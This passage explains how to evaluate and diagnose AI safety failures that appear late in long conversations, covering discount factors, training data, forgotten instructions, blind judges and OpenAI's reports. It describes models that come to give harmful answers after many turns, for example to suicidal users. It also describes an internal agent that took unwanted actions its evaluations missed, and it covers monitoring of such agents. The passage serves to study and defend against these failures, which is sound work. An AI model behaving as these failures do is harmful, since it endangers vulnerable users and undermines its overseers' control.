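If the model helps with the openly harmful request even when it comes alone, its refusals are weak in general. If it fails only after a history, comparing the neutral and meaning-changing versions shows whether length alone can cause the failure or the content matters. A model that helps with the ambiguous request in the third version has failed to use what the user said earlier. The evaluator can repeat the test with a short history that contains the same statement, to check whether the model fails to connect the statement to the request even then or only when many turns separate them.

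The evaluator needs about 190 independent trials per version to tell a 2% failure rate from a 6% one, if the difference must be twice its standard error.

A neutral history may delay a refusal without preventing it. *When Refusals Fail*, a 2025 study of agents given long contexts, found that irrelevant padding increased the share of refusals that came only after the agent had started the task. Evaluators should record when the model refuses, since the steps it took before refusing may already have done harm.

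Salmani and Lewis provide some evidence that the content of the conversation history matters. As their conversations went on, a safety classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. The latest message alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the decline. But an indirect request can look safe to a classifier, and they acknowledge that a hostile history may also affect how the judge scores later replies.

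The matched test doesn't show whether an early reply caused the failure. In the running example, the failure rate is zero until turn 10, although the choice that matters comes at turn 2. To find such a choice, the evaluator can continue the conversation from each of the two possible replies at turn 2, as MTSA does in training. If the conversations that continue from the question end safely and the others don't, the early reply matters.

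### Telling the causes apart

The table lists five possible causes of a late failure and a result that would point to each. Several can be present at once.

| Possible cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Discount between turns | Raising γ, with everything else fixed, makes early replies safer, and lower values fail at shorter delays |
| Training data with single replies only | Training on whole conversations with the same method removes the failure |
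| Training cut-off | The failure rate jumps after the last turn seen in training, and the jump moves when the cut-off moves |
| Forgotten instructions | A neutral history alone causes failures, and repeating the instruction near the end prevents them |
| Judge blind to history | People who read whole training conversations find harm that the training judge scored as safe |

Checking the judge first makes sense because it requires no new training. If the judge gave a harmful conversation a cost of zero, raising γ won't help.

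Repeating the instruction also takes little effort. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a similar reminder on models that had to infer a harmful aim from fragments in a long text, followed by a neutral question. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) made all three models safer, which suggests that they could often infer the aim but didn't act on it. The effect on harmless requests varied by model. A reminder may therefore just make a model more cautious in general, so the evaluator should test it on harmless conversations too.

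To test the effect of discounting, the evaluator has to train several copies of the same model with different values of γ. The training data, simulated users, turn limit, judge and number of updates should stay the same. The trace parameter λ should be 1 in every run so that it doesn't also reduce the weight of late harms. Each value of γ needs several runs because training is noisy.

The running example predicts what such a comparison should find. Keep the eight points from turns 2 to 9 and the 12-point harm, but move the harm later, with no extra reward in between. The assistant should learn to go along once the harm comes late enough:

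| γ | Earliest turn at which the harm no longer deters the assistant |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 46 |
| 1 | never |

A real model would not switch this sharply, because what it learns from one delay affects how it handles others. But if a discount is the cause, models trained with lower values of γ should fail at shorter delays. If all four models fail equally often, the cause is probably something else. If only their late refusals differ, the discount's effect on early replies doesn't explain the difference.

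No one appears to have published this comparison for conversational safety. The closest test of γ, by Ding and colleagues, used math problems with at most three turns.

There is better evidence on training data. Hu and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on either single-turn or multi-turn data. The table gives the percentage of multi-turn test dialogues that passed their safety threshold:

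| Training data | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| Multi-turn | 41.6 | 55.5 |

The untrained model scored 12.6%. The gap was already about 20 points after supervised training, in which the model imitates good replies with no return to discount, so the data can make a large difference without any change in γ. However, the researchers built the test dialogues in much the same way as the multi-turn training data, which probably favored the models trained on it.

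Single-turn data can improve multi-turn safety. TRACE roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks using 400 single-turn examples. An evaluator therefore needs a comparison like this one before blaming a late failure on single-turn training data.

### Evidence from deployed models

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reported that the post appeared as the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI didn't publish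 a failure rate or identify a cause, and its description would fit most of the causes in the table.

OpenAI later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to whole conversations or single replies. Fewer than 5% of conversations fail if it refers to whole conversations, but most 20-turn conversations could still contain a failure if it refers to single replies.

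OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. The tests used deliberately difficult scenarios in which the risk became clear over time.

OpenAI gave no baselines, and it is unclear whether these figures are relative increases or percentage points. A relative increase of 50% could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, which would leave most responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would eliminate three quarters of the unsafe responses.

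The same update introduced *safety summaries*, short factual notes that carry safety-relevant context from one conversation to later ones. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. In tests spanning several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These figures again come without baselines.

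The summaries address a problem that no discount factor within a single conversation can solve, but they can also introduce errors. In OpenAI's own evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A matched test for such a system should include a version in which the model receives the revealing history only as a summary.

OpenAI's clearest evidence about a cause of late failures comes from agents rather than ordinary chats. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI paused access after the model took unwanted actions that the company's existing evaluations had missed. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts, and that training them to remember instructions kept the model aligned for longer.

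This points to forgotten instructions as one cause, although OpenAI gave no figures. OpenAI also concluded that evaluations should match the length of real use, and it added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When it replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it rated the missed ones as low severity. Training conversations also have to be long enough for the model to start forgetting, because setting γ to 1 would not by itself have exposed the memory problem.
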